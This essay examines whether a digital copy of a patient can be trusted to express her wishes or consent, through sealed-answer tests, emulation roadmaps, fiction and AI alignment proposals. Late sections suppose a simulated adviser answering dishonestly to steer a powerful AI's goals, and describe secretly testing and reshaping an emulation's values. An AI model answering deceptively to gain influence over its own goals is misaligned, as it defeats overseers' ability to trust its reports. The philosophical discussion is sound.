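Anaesthetists face a real version of this problem. A patient given a muscle relaxant can't move or speak, even if the anaesthetic fails and she is awake. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist puts a tight cuff on one arm to keep the relaxant out of it, then asks her to squeeze a hand. This lets her answer, but only if someone suspects she might be awake and asks.

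### "This is what I want": twenty sealed answers

The copy is probably the best authority on its own wishes. But its statements about what Ann wants can be checked against her own wishes, if she records them before the scan.

On Sunday, before the scan, Ann could answer twenty yes-or-no questions and leave her answers with a notary in a sealed envelope. The questions could include whether she would risk her speech for a good chance of walking again, whether, if she had only a year to live, she would want her daughter to know, and whether she would rather spend her savings on a private nurse than move in with her sister. After the scan, someone who hasn't seen her answers asks the copy the same questions, and then the notary opens the envelope. In this example, 19 of the copy's 20 answers match Ann's.

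The doctors want to know whether they have a faithful copy, which agrees with Ann 95% of the time, or a generic model that sounds like her and agrees with her 70% of the time. Each match is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely from the faithful copy. The single mismatch is only 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth, as likely. If the answers are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole test is

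(0.95 ÷ 0.70)¹⁹ × (0.05 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 55

so the result favours the faithful copy by about 55 to 1. Doctors who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 98% confident. If they had given the faithful copy only one chance in ten, they should be at about 86%.

With 18 matches the ratio falls to about 7, and with 17 it slightly favours the generic model. Twenty questions are also too few to separate a very good copy from a fairly good one, since 19 matches favour a copy that agrees 95% of the time over one that agrees 85% by less than 3 to 1.

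The choice of questions matters even more. If nearly everybody answers the questions the same way Ann does, a generic model might agree with her 93% of the time. Nineteen matches would then give a ratio of about 1.07, which is too close to 1 to help distinguish her copy from the generic model. The useful questions are those she answers differently from people like her.

The questions should also be ones she has a settled view on. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated only about 81% of their own survey answers after two weeks. If Ann were as inconsistent on all twenty questions, even an exact copy would match only about 16 of her answers, and the formula would favour the generic model by about 10 to 1. She could avoid this by answering a longer list twice, some weeks apart, and sealing only the answers that stayed the same.

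Leaked answers would ruin the test. A construct might have been trained on an email in which Ann discussed the questions, and an emulation would remember filling in the form. The emulation could repeat her "yes" to the question about her speech even if the scan had damaged the fears and hopes that led her to write it. Its answer would then be good evidence of its memory but weak evidence of its judgment. If Ann survives the scan, the doctors can ask her and the copy new questions in separate rooms on Monday morning, but they can't do this if the scan destroys her brain.

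Success on old questions makes the copy a credible witness to what Ann wanted on Sunday, but it doesn't guarantee success on new ones. The operation may involve a risk that Ann never considered, and the copy may have changed since the envelope was opened.

### What the emulation's builders would measure

The envelope tests only the copy's answers. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University, sets out levels of achievement that begin with the brain itself. The lowest are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete three-dimensional scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. The higher levels correspond quite closely to the parts of the upload's statement.

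| Level | What the emulation must do | Part of the statement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional | Produce basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states | None |
| 4. Species generic | Show the full range of human behaviour and learning | None |
| 5. Individual | Resemble the original brain's activity more than any other brain's, and keep most memories and skills | "This is what I want" |
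| 6a. Social role | Fill a person's role, at best well enough to fool people who know them | "This is what I want", less directly |
| 6b. Mind | Have the same kind of experiences as the original | "I am conscious" |
| 6c. Personal identity | Continue the original person | "I am still her" |

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on levels 1 to 5 and set the others aside as poorly understood and hard to measure. The most detailed early plan for emulation therefore offered no way to check whether an upload was conscious or the same person as the original.

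Even level 5 requires only that the copy be closer to Ann than to anybody else, which is less than her doctors need. A copy could meet it and still get her view of the operation wrong. Perfect agreement would be too strict a standard, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic in places, so two exact emulations could drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances.

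At its most demanding, level 6a includes a personalised Turing test, in which people familiar with Ann can't tell whether the answers come from her or from the emulation. The result depends heavily on the judges. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports an experiment with strangers, in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine that were both trying to seem human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the later journal publication of such results. Ann's sister would be harder to fool than a stranger, but the experts on Dennett's work often mistook a much older model's answers for his.

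The roadmap suggests ways to validate an emulation without human judges. Engineers could run a small emulation in as much detail as they can, then simplify it step by step to find out when its behaviour changes. They could also generate artificial brain tissue on a computer, cut it into virtual slices, and check whether their software reconstructs the wiring correctly. Because they made the tissue, they would know the correct answer, just as the notary does.

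### A battery of tests

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, go much further into what to test. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on uploading, and they take it as an axiom that emulation will work. They ask how much detail an emulation needs, given that detail costs money. For example, a computer advances a simulated brain in small steps of time, and halving the length of each step typically doubles the computation. If the steps are too long, neurons can start firing together in a way they never did in the living brain.

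To look for faults like this in the network's activity, researchers would measure how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how strongly their firing is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. They would also use ordinary psychological tests of attention, memory, planning, language and movement. In the Stroop test, for instance, the subject sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink's colour. Linssen and Koene also suggest testing the person's professional skills and specific personal memories.

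They want each score to match the original's, not to be as high as possible. If Ann is dyslexic, her copy should be too, and an upload that reads faster than she does has failed as a copy, even though it may be an improvement.

Personal memories deserve special attention because a small error in the scan could remove them. Linssen and Koene cite a map of a fly larva's brain that, proofreading suggested, was missing some connections. They warn that such gaps could appear as amnesia in a person. An upload missing the original's memories of the week of her father's stroke might do well on every general test and still give a very different answer about the operation.

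Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion. There is no agreed list of tests or pass mark. They also recommend testing soon after the upload, because losing one's body may change one's personality and goals. Early testing is sensible for finding faults in the scan, but doctors can't use an early score to judge how much the copy has changed since.

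For consent, the battery gives too little weight to preferences. Planning puzzles and vocabulary tests could show that the copy thinks as well as Ann without showing whether it would take the same risks. I would add the sealed answers and some choices with real consequences, because people don't always act as they say they would.

### Twenty-five hours with a psychologist

Terasem, a movement founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, wants to test a bolder hypothesis with less information about the brain. It proposes that enough recorded detail about a person, called a *mindfile*, can be combined with future software, called *mindware*, to produce a conscious version of that person. This report would call that version a construct, since nobody scans the brain.

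In the planned experiment, psychologists assess the person from recorded interactions, later interview the software, and compare the two, with twenty-five hours allowed before and after. Participants can also say in advance whether they would agree to be "downloaded" into a regenerated body or would prefer to remain virtual. That consent comes from the original, so if the software turned out to be conscious, nobody would have asked for its own.

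The data collection continues. In 2024, Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* presented new questionnaires for LifeNaut, Terasem's service for storing mindfiles. In 2025, the journal published Ruben Novoa's article "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?"

In twenty-five hours of conversation, psychologists with good records of the person could catch the software inventing memories or losing track of its opinions, so the experiment would be a decent test of likeness. But psychologists can't observe consciousness in a transcript any more than Ann's doctors can. The design may have looked more convincing before language models could keep up a human persona. Today, an expert who is impressed after a week with a construct has mainly shown that it imitates the person well.

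### How far emulation has got

As of late 2026, nobody had an emulation, even of a fly, on which these tests could be fully run. The roadmap's ladder shows fairly clearly what is missing.

The wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain is a large part of a level 2 database. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Philip Shiu and his colleagues used that map to build the model on which later claims of an uploaded fly were based. They switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and predicted which other neurons would respond and help to start feeding. Experiments on living flies supported many of the predictions. This is an impressive check on a few circuits, but the experiments used different flies from the one scanned, so they test what fruit flies have in common and can't show that the model captured anything specific to the scanned fly.

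To test an emulation of an individual animal, researchers need measurements taken from that animal before the scan. The MICrONS project published such data in 2025. Its scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of tissue. Modellers can use these data to check whether a reconstruction responds as that piece of brain did. However, the tissue was a tiny part of the mouse's brain, and the project did not produce an emulated mouse.

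For a real equivalent of the sealed envelope, researchers might train one fly to avoid a smell and another to seek it out, then scan both brains and build an emulation of each without knowing which was which. If each emulation reliably responded to the smell as its original did, it would have preserved something the individual fly had learned. No one appears to have done this yet with a whole-brain emulation of any animal.

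Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that the most likely obstacles would be computing power and money for scanning. The fly model is small enough to run on a laptop, so computing power doesn't limit it. The harder problem, as Mineault described, has been that the wiring map leaves out so much about how the synapses work.

### When a language model reports on itself

Constructs already exist, and they can easily be made to say "I am conscious." Their claim is even weaker evidence than an emulation's. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) includes a chapter on what he calls the mimicry argument, which holds that if something was made to resemble a thing on the surface, the resemblance is poor evidence that it has the same hidden features. For example, a plastic owl made to scare pigeons looks like an owl, but its appearance is poor evidence that it can hunt. Language models learn to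 imitate human writing, in which people constantly mention their feelings. An emulation is different because its builders copy the brain's mechanism, and what it says follows from that. Schneider wrote in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that models like ChatGPT are not conscious, though she regards some other existing systems as serious contenders.

Researchers can separately test whether a model's statements about itself ever depend on what is happening inside it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. Then he added that pattern to the model's activity while it was processing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case the model wrote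 that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything that could have revealed the concept.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, even at the most favourable settings. But it almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one. If it made this mistake 1% of the time, a correct report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.01, or 20. A failure to notice would have a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.8, so it would be very weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

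The experiment works for the same reason as Ann's envelope. Lindsey knew the right answer, and the model could not have got it from anything people had written. Nobody can test "I am conscious" this way, because nobody knows how to add consciousness to a model or remove it and see whether the report changes. Lindsey doesn't claim his results show that Claude has experiences, and he warns that some of the detail in its reports may be made up.

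A construct of Ann might one day report reliably on its own internal states. If it said it was frightened of the operation, researchers might find a fear-like pattern in its activity. Her doctors would then know something about the program, but they would still have to find out whether Ann was frightened.

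## The copy that is edited or rerun until it agrees

Suppose Ann's copy is accurate, and before the scan she signed a valid document appointing it to decide for her. The hospital still controls the computer. It can change what the copy remembers, what it sees and how fast it runs. If the copy gives an unwelcome answer, the hospital can delete that run and start again from Monday's scan, and the restarted copy will think nobody has asked it before. Doctors can also ask a human patient a second time, but she will remember refusing and can complain about the pressure.

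### One "yes" in fifty runs

Say the copy agrees to the operation in 5% of runs. Its answers may vary because the emulation includes some of the brain's random noise, or because the doctor words the question a little differently each time. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty will agree is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If the copy agreed in only 1% of runs, the hospital would need about 255 runs to have the same chance of getting a yes. A program without randomness would repeat its refusal whenever it got exactly the same input, but the hospital could try fifty wordings and keep one that got the copy to agree.

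The recording of the successful run could be genuine. It might show a doctor explaining the risks fairly, and the copy asking good questions, thinking for a while and saying yes. A viewer would find nothing wrong with it, because the hospital has deleted the runs in which the copy refused.

How strongly the recording supports consent depends on how the hospital got it. In a hypothetical case, a copy of someone who favoured the operation would agree in 90% of runs, and a copy of someone who opposed it would agree in 5%. If the hospital planned a single run and reported the result, a "yes" has a Bayes factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, in favour of the patient being willing. If it ran the copy fifty times and showed only one "yes", the factor falls to about 1.08, because either copy would very probably have agreed at least once.

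The hospital also can't claim that it is just obeying Ann's delegate. She appointed "the emulation made from tomorrow's scan", and by Friday evening fifty emulations fit that description. If the hospital creates all fifty, hears them and then chooses which one to obey, the hospital is making the decision. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the Oxford roadmap, raises a related worry that people might stuff the ballot box in elections with copies of themselves.

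### Recording the refusals

Medical research has had a similar problem. A drug company that runs twenty trials and publishes the one that worked can mislead doctors without falsifying anything. Since 2005, leading medical journals have therefore required researchers who want to publish a trial to register it before enrolling patients.

Ann's hospital could similarly write down, before the first run, the question, the information the copy will get, the speed at which it will run, the number of runs and the rule for combining their answers. It would then log every run, including any it stopped halfway. The rule for combining answers matters because a copy that agrees only one time in twenty could still say "yes" in a single honest run. If Ann's document required at least three agreements in five runs, the chance of getting a "yes" would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. But if emulations are conscious,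 the extra runs would mean waking four more minds, asking them about a dangerous operation and switching them off.

A log that the hospital keeps is weak protection, because the hospital could rehearse on a secret copy until it found a persuasive wording, then perform and record only the official run. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, warned that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". He suggested legal protection for emulated people, or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption and tamper-resistant machines.

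An independent custodian could hold the key needed to run the scan, count how often anyone uses it, and approve the question. The custodian could also keep a digital fingerprint of Monday's scan, a short code calculated from the whole file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Without that fingerprint, the hospital could edit the copy and still expect it to do well on Ann's sealed questions. If the hospital removed only Ann's fear of losing her speech from the copy, the other nineteen answers could all match, and the test would still favour a faithful copy by 55 to 1.

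### A willing man, saved to disk

qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) is fiction, written in the style of an encyclopedia article. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, describes the author's original intent as exploring dehumanisation and automation, but the story also works as a thought experiment about consent.

In the story, a researcher called Miguel Acevedo becomes the first person whose brain scan can run on a computer. He is enthusiastic about the project when he is scanned in 2031, so every copy wakes up cheerful and eager to know which experiment it will take part in. Most other people's scans wake up terrified, and there are standard procedures for securing their cooperation, but Acevedo's copies cooperate without them. After a few hundred hours of work, the copies perform worse and then openly revolt, so users do better to start again with a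 fresh copy. The original Acevedo comes to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted, but American courts rule that he can't control how people use it.

Acevedo's users can get his agreement without editing his values, because he was willing when he was scanned and they can restart the scan whenever they like. Each copy may agree sincerely, but its agreement isn't informed, because it doesn't know what happened to the copies before it. If it learned that they had all rebelled within weeks, it might well refuse at the start. Copies, as well as outside inspectors, should therefore be able to read a log of earlier runs. Telling Ann's copy that eleven earlier runs refused might influence its answer, but a person who had refused eleven times would normally know it.

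### Joe's copy confesses

In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the science fiction series *Black Mirror*, people can have digital copies of themselves made, called cookies. A woman named Greta has one made to run her home. The copy refuses, so a technician named Matt makes it live through six months in an empty world, which takes a few seconds of real time. When he comes back, it agrees to work. He has not changed its memories or values, and a transcript of their final conversation might contain no threat.

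Later in the episode, Matt is living in a snowbound cabin with a man called Joe. After what seems like five years of near silence, Matt gets him to talk about his past, and Joe confesses to killing his former fiancée's father. The cabin turns out to be inside a cookie, and the Joe who confessed is a copy. The police will use his confession to convict the real Joe, who is in custody.

Existing law would give Joe's lawyers substantial grounds for challenging the confession. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excludes a confession unless the prosecution proves that nobody obtained it by oppression, or by saying or doing something likely to make it unreliable. The rule applies even if the confession may be true. Five years of near isolation would seem to qualify as oppression, though what the copy experiences as five years may take very little time outside the simulation.

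The American cases on informants resemble the plot more closely. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an undercover officer posing as a prisoner didn't have to warn a suspect of his right to silence before asking about a murder. A year later, in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, it held that a prisoner's confession was coerced because an informant had offered to protect him from violent inmates if he told the truth. Under these rulings, it might be lawful for Matt to trick Joe's copy into trusting him but unlawful to exploit the copy's isolation.

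But these rules protect people from having their own confessions used against them, and the prosecution would have trouble saying who confessed here. If the copy is Joe, it has his rights, and the police have questioned him for years without a lawyer. If it is somebody else, its statement isn't Joe's confession, and it remembers a killing it didn't commit, just as Ann's copy remembers a document it may never have signed. It would then be monstrous to punish the copy. At the end of the episode, a police officer sets it to experience a thousand years a minute, or 480,000 years over an eight-hour shift.

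The prosecution's best answer is probably to treat the copy as physical evidence. Under the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, nobody can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court decided that this didn't stop the police from having a doctor take a suspect's blood, since blood is not testimony. The prosecution could argue that a brain scan is more like a blood sample than a statement. But the Court also suggested that a lie-detector test might be different, because it uses bodily responses to find out what a suspect would otherwise have to tell. Questioning a copy would reveal such information far more thoroughly. If the privilege against self-incrimination is to protect Joe at all, it seems that it would have to cover the statements of a copy made by scanning him against his will.

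The evidence could be poor as well as unfair. If an innocent man's copy confessed under pressure in 5% of runs, detectives who ran it fifty times would probably get a confession. A detail that only the killer could know would be much better evidence, provided nobody had told it to the copy.

### Consent before there is anyone to ask

Greta chose to have herself copied, a choice her copy would not have made. Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Terasem, offers two ways to obtain consent for a copy that doesn't exist yet. She calls such copies "mindclones" in her essay *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

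One option is for somebody else to consent for the mindclone, as parents do for a newborn baby. An ethics committee or a guardian would act in the future mindclone's best interests and approve its development in stages. Engineers would first build software that can reason but isn't conscious. They would then add emotions, which instruments could measure but nobody would feel, and the original's memories. They would connect these parts with a "consciousness bridge" only at the end. As in early drug trials, the committee would start by approving a small amount of consciousness for a short time, and the engineers would put the mindclone to sleep if their equipment showed a serious problem.

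The gradual approach is sensible, but it requires engineers to know which connection will make the software conscious, and nobody knows that. The comparison with parents is also limited, because parents who consent to surgery on a baby waive a right the baby already has. Before the mindclone exists, the committee has nobody's right to waive, so it is really licensing an experiment. Rothblatt partly concedes this when she writes that nobody can have a right to decide whether to be born. Once the mindclone can understand and answer questions, the committee should have to ask for its consent, much as parents lose the power to decide for a child who grows up.

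She also proposes that the original's consent is enough, because the original and the mindclone are the same person. She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery, which people may choose even if it makes them almost unrecognisable. This depends on the view of identity that is hard to defend when both are alive. Even if she is right about identity, a patient who agrees to one facelift can refuse the next. Ann's signature on Sunday might permit the hospital to start her copy, but it wouldn't permit fifty restarts after the copy had objected.

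Ann might not know enough to consent. Live Science reports that a scan that destroys the brain would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. In the same article, Sandberg warned that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to look after. He told Gizmodo that an emulation might have a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes, and asked when anyone should switch it off. Ann could leave instructions for that situation. They would be most useful if the copy couldn't speak, and should carry much less weight if it could speak and disagreed.

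Consent to being started would also leave the copy in the hospital's power. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) treats you as vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation needs electricity, memory and surroundings that don't deceive it, and may have to get them all from one company. Passengers on a plane also depend on others for their lives, but they accepted that dependence when they chose to board.

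Chomanski imagines a genie offering a man called Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life. The child will have a good chance of a decent life, but Balthasar will hold a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Chomanski thinks accepting is permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In our world, it depends on whether institutions can stop people like Balthasar from abusing the device. Chomanski therefore worries about committees like Rothblatt's. He points out that we have little solid evidence on how well existing research ethics boards protect their subjects, and that board members have interests of their own.

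Chomanski's alternative is to let emulations earn money and pay competing protection agencies, which would risk losing any client they neglected. This might work for an emulation that keeps running and has its own money, but Ann's copy can't change agencies if the hospital deletes it as soon as it complains. He adds in a note that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency before the scan. Ann would have reason to do this whether or not the copy will be her, because it may approve an operation on her.

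### When the copy has been made to want it

Instead of rerunning the copy until it happens to agree, a hospital could edit it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the company secretly tests whether she would act against human interests. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. Its engineers discover that she does office work best if she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Eventually she holds the values they want, and those values feel authentic to her.

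There is a serious case for counting the consent of someone like Emma. Nobody chooses their first values, and Ann's fear of losing her speech came from her father's stroke, which she didn't choose. Bradley and Saad discuss the philosopher Steve Petersen's "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes people to order. Petersen argues that it could be permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that longs to plunge into the Sun and send back data. It knows its designers gave it this wish and is delighted to have it. Keeping Sun Probe at home for its own good would deny it what it wants most.

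Bradley and Saad reply that, unlike Sun Probe, Emma doesn't start out with her values. The company has to shape them, and her consent can't cover the process that produced it, because that process came first. They add that her consent can't be informed if her training depends on deceiving her. They would also demand stronger evidence of consent to something that harms her for other people's benefit, just as doctors demand stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from someone who needs routine treatment. Even if she consents at one stage, further changes to her mind may mean she no longer consents at the next.

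In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman similarly hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without it, but that consent alone is not reliable protection. Someone may have engineered the consent, or copied an unusually compliant mind to form a huge exploited workforce. An employer could do the second without editing anyone, by scanning a thousand people and making a million copies of the one who never refuses.

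Sun Probe's wishes give us a reason to care what happens to it, even if its designers shouldn't have made it that way. The same is true of a copy edited to enjoy dangerous experiments on itself. But Ann is the one having the operation, and the edited copy's enthusiasm gives it no authority over her body. She appointed a delegate with her values. If the hospital has replaced those values to get a "yes", her sister learns from the answer what the hospital wants rather than what Ann would choose.

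Changing someone's mind by physical means doesn't always invalidate their consent. A severely depressed man may refuse a life-saving operation, take antidepressants for two months and then agree to it. His doctors should accept his new answer, provided he agreed to the drugs and they didn't keep changing the prescription until he said yes to surgery. He also remembers refusing, so he can compare his old reasons with his new ones.

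Ann's copy could have something close to this protection. Emma had no coherent earlier self who could have approved her training, but the hospital still has Monday's scan of Ann. The hospital could start an unedited copy from that scan, explain what it wants to change and why, and ask whether the copy agrees. Asking the edited copy would be useless, because the hospital could have edited that answer too. If the unedited copy agreed to lose its fear of surgery, that would be a real reason to trust the result, though Ann's document would still have to allow such changes. The custodian would also have to check how many unedited copies the hospital had asked.

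## The copy given time to reflect

If Ann's copy ran about 11,000 times faster than a brain, it could think for ten years during an eight-hour night. By morning it could have read every study of the operation, along with memoirs by patients who had it or refused it, and worked out what it thinks about death and about depending on other people. Nobody has edited the copy or discarded earlier runs of it. Ann opposed the operation on Sunday, but the copy now says she should have it.

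The copy seems to have done the reflection that Ann's considered will requires. But it has also lived through ten years that she hasn't, so the doctors may be listening to someone who is no longer like Ann.

### What an adviser would want for you

Some philosophers hold *ideal-advisor theories*, which support the copy's claim. On these theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Peter Railton, who developed one in the 1980s, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he doesn't want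 them.

The adviser's wishes for himself don't matter. Michael Smith, who gives a similar account of what people have reason to do, describes a squash player so angry after a bad loss that he would hit his opponent with his racket if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of him would be calm and shake hands, but would advise the angry player to leave the court.

After ten years of reflection, Ann's copy may have accepted dying, but its advice has to suit Ann herself, who is in bed and frightened.

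These theories are attractive because they explain how Ann could be wrong about her own good without relying on anyone else's idea of a good life. Only a better-informed Ann overrules Sunday's Ann. However, the theories describe what is good for her or what she has reason to do, not what she has agreed to.

### Knowing every life from the inside

Railton and Smith both require the adviser to know a great deal. To compare life in a wheelchair with the life Ann might have after surgery, the adviser should know what each is like to live, and reading about them isn't enough for that. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one mind may be unable to hold all this knowledge.

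If the adviser tries out the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life led in ignorance of what the rest of society offers. Someone who has already been a banker in Chicago can't find out what that life is like, because she knows too much. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. But nobody knows how a mind would respond to recovering the memories of hundreds of lifetimes at once, or whether it would form a single opinion about them.

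Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the same information strikes people differently. A timid woman can learn every fact about a life of adventure and still not appreciate it as a bold woman would. To appreciate it that way, she would have to become bold, and then she would no longer see the attraction of a quiet life. Rosati therefore doubts that any one point of view would let a person appreciate all her possible lives.

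Sobel and Rosati also question the adviser's authority. Sobel suggests that a greatly improved self might see the actual person's life as we might see life after a severe brain injury, and perhaps think that person would be better off dead. Rosati asks why anyone should care what such an adviser wants. The fact that it developed from you isn't reason enough, because you could turn into someone whose opinions you would have good reason to ignore.

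Emulation would remove some of the practical obstacles. Engineers could start a hundred copies of Ann, give each a different life and no knowledge of the others, and compare their reports, which isn't possible with Sobel's single adviser. But the copies would grow increasingly different from one another, and the engineers would still need some way to combine their opinions.

The objections are weaker when the copy reflects only a little. A copy that spends a weekend reading about the operation is still recognisably Ann, and its advice may correct a simple mistake, as Lonnie-Plus's did. More time and experience would make the copy wiser, but they would also make the objections stronger.

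### Defining a person's values by a simulation

AI researchers took up the idea for a practical reason. A very powerful AI would need goals, and nobody can write down everything that people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for the alternative, in which designers describe a process for finding the right values and tell the AI to follow whatever that process would find. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, expresses this as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a score:

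U(world) = how good I would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to make such a definition exact. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, describes the proposal in steps, each of which assumes something about the copy.

1. **Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.** Christiano's idea was to use the simplest model that fits a large set of observations of the person. This assumes that the model will stay accurate in situations unlike any in the data. A model could match everything a man did in forty years of ordinary life and still go wrong after two centuries alone in a simulated study.

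2. **Specify the surroundings in which the simulated person will think.** They would include a very powerful computer to help. The blog post objects that these choices hide value judgments. Hungry people are less charitable, so perhaps the simulated person should never be hungry. But being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others who are.

3. **Let the simulated person reflect for centuries.** This step assumes stability. The simulated person has to stay sane, go on caring about the question, and not drift so far that the conclusions belong to somebody else. Christiano wanted the reflection to continue until its conclusions had probably settled. That would rule out a passing mood, but not a fixed obsession, which is also very stable.

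4. **Take whatever utility function the person produces as the definition of value.** Here the proposal assumes honesty. The simulated person may realise that a powerful AI will act on the answer, and could use it to demand a pleasant eternity for simulated people. Critics also worried that someone clever enough to predict the AI might be open to its influence and give it a goal that was easy to achieve.

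Christiano's proposal makes the simulated person's answer right by definition, so nobody could catch a dishonest answer at the last step by comparing it with the right one. Ann's sealed envelope worked because the notary held answers that didn't come from the copy, and Christiano's scheme has no such answers.

There may also be no simulation to question. The definition sets the AI's goal without requiring anyone to run the simulation, just as we can define the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰) without being able to count them. The verdict would then be the AI's estimate of what a person who never existed would have concluded, with no record of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Christiano later noted that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

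He claimed only that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He never presented it as a solution to the problem of controlling AI. His claim is reasonable for a first attempt, but a surgeon would need stronger assurance before relying on a copy's consent to operate.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

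Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment, had made a less formal proposal in 2004. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help would give him box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do something similar for everybody, and called its target *coherent extrapolated volition*. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do roughly what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only where most of these extrapolated people would predictably want the same thing. For example,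 nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky also described three problems an extrapolation can have. *Spread* is when nobody can predict what the person would want, *muddle* is when the person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred's case has almost no distance, because he only has to look in the box. If a copy of Ann came back after ten years with a theory of selfhood she couldn't follow, the distance would be large.

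The proposal is more cautious than Christiano's, because the AI would hold back when its extrapolations disagree. A hospital could apply the same rule to a single patient and ignore the patient's reflecting copies unless nearly all of them gave the same advice. The rule would help only if the copies usually agreed.

### Two Anns with the same reading list

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was sympathetic to defining value by idealised reflection, but he argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that a person's conclusions can depend on the order in which she reads, meets people and has experiences, even if she eventually gets through all of it. If so, there is no single thing she would want on reflection, and anyone who defines value this way has to choose among her possible selves.

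Suppose the hospital starts two copies of Ann and gives them the same ten-year reading list. Half the list is memoirs by people who lost their speech and built good lives, which make the operation less frightening. The other half is by people who use wheelchairs and live well, which makes refusing less frightening. The first copy starts with a year of the speech memoirs and the second with a year of the wheelchair memoirs. Each then alternates between the two kinds.

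After a year, the first copy no longer fears the operation and badly wants to walk again. It admires the wheelchair memoirs, but sees them as the work of brave people making the best of things. The second copy has decided that its need to walk was mostly prejudice. When it reaches the speech memoirs, it reads them as a warning about how much people will risk to be like everybody else.

For example, a copy's view could be scored, with zero meaning undecided and a positive number meaning in favour of surgery. A year of reading moves the copy two points in the direction the reading favours if the copy is undecided or already leans that way, but only one point if it leans the other way.

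| | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech memoirs first | +2 | +1 | +5 |
| Wheelchair memoirs first | −2 | −1 | −5 |

By year 10 both copies have read the same books, and they disagree more than they did after two years. More time doesn't help, because each uses it to strengthen the view it already has.

The order in which the copies consider the studies wouldn't matter if they were only estimating a risk correctly, because each study would multiply the odds by its Bayes factor, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. But even if the copies agree about how many patients lose their speech, they disagree about how bad that would be, and their earlier conclusions about that shape what they learn next.

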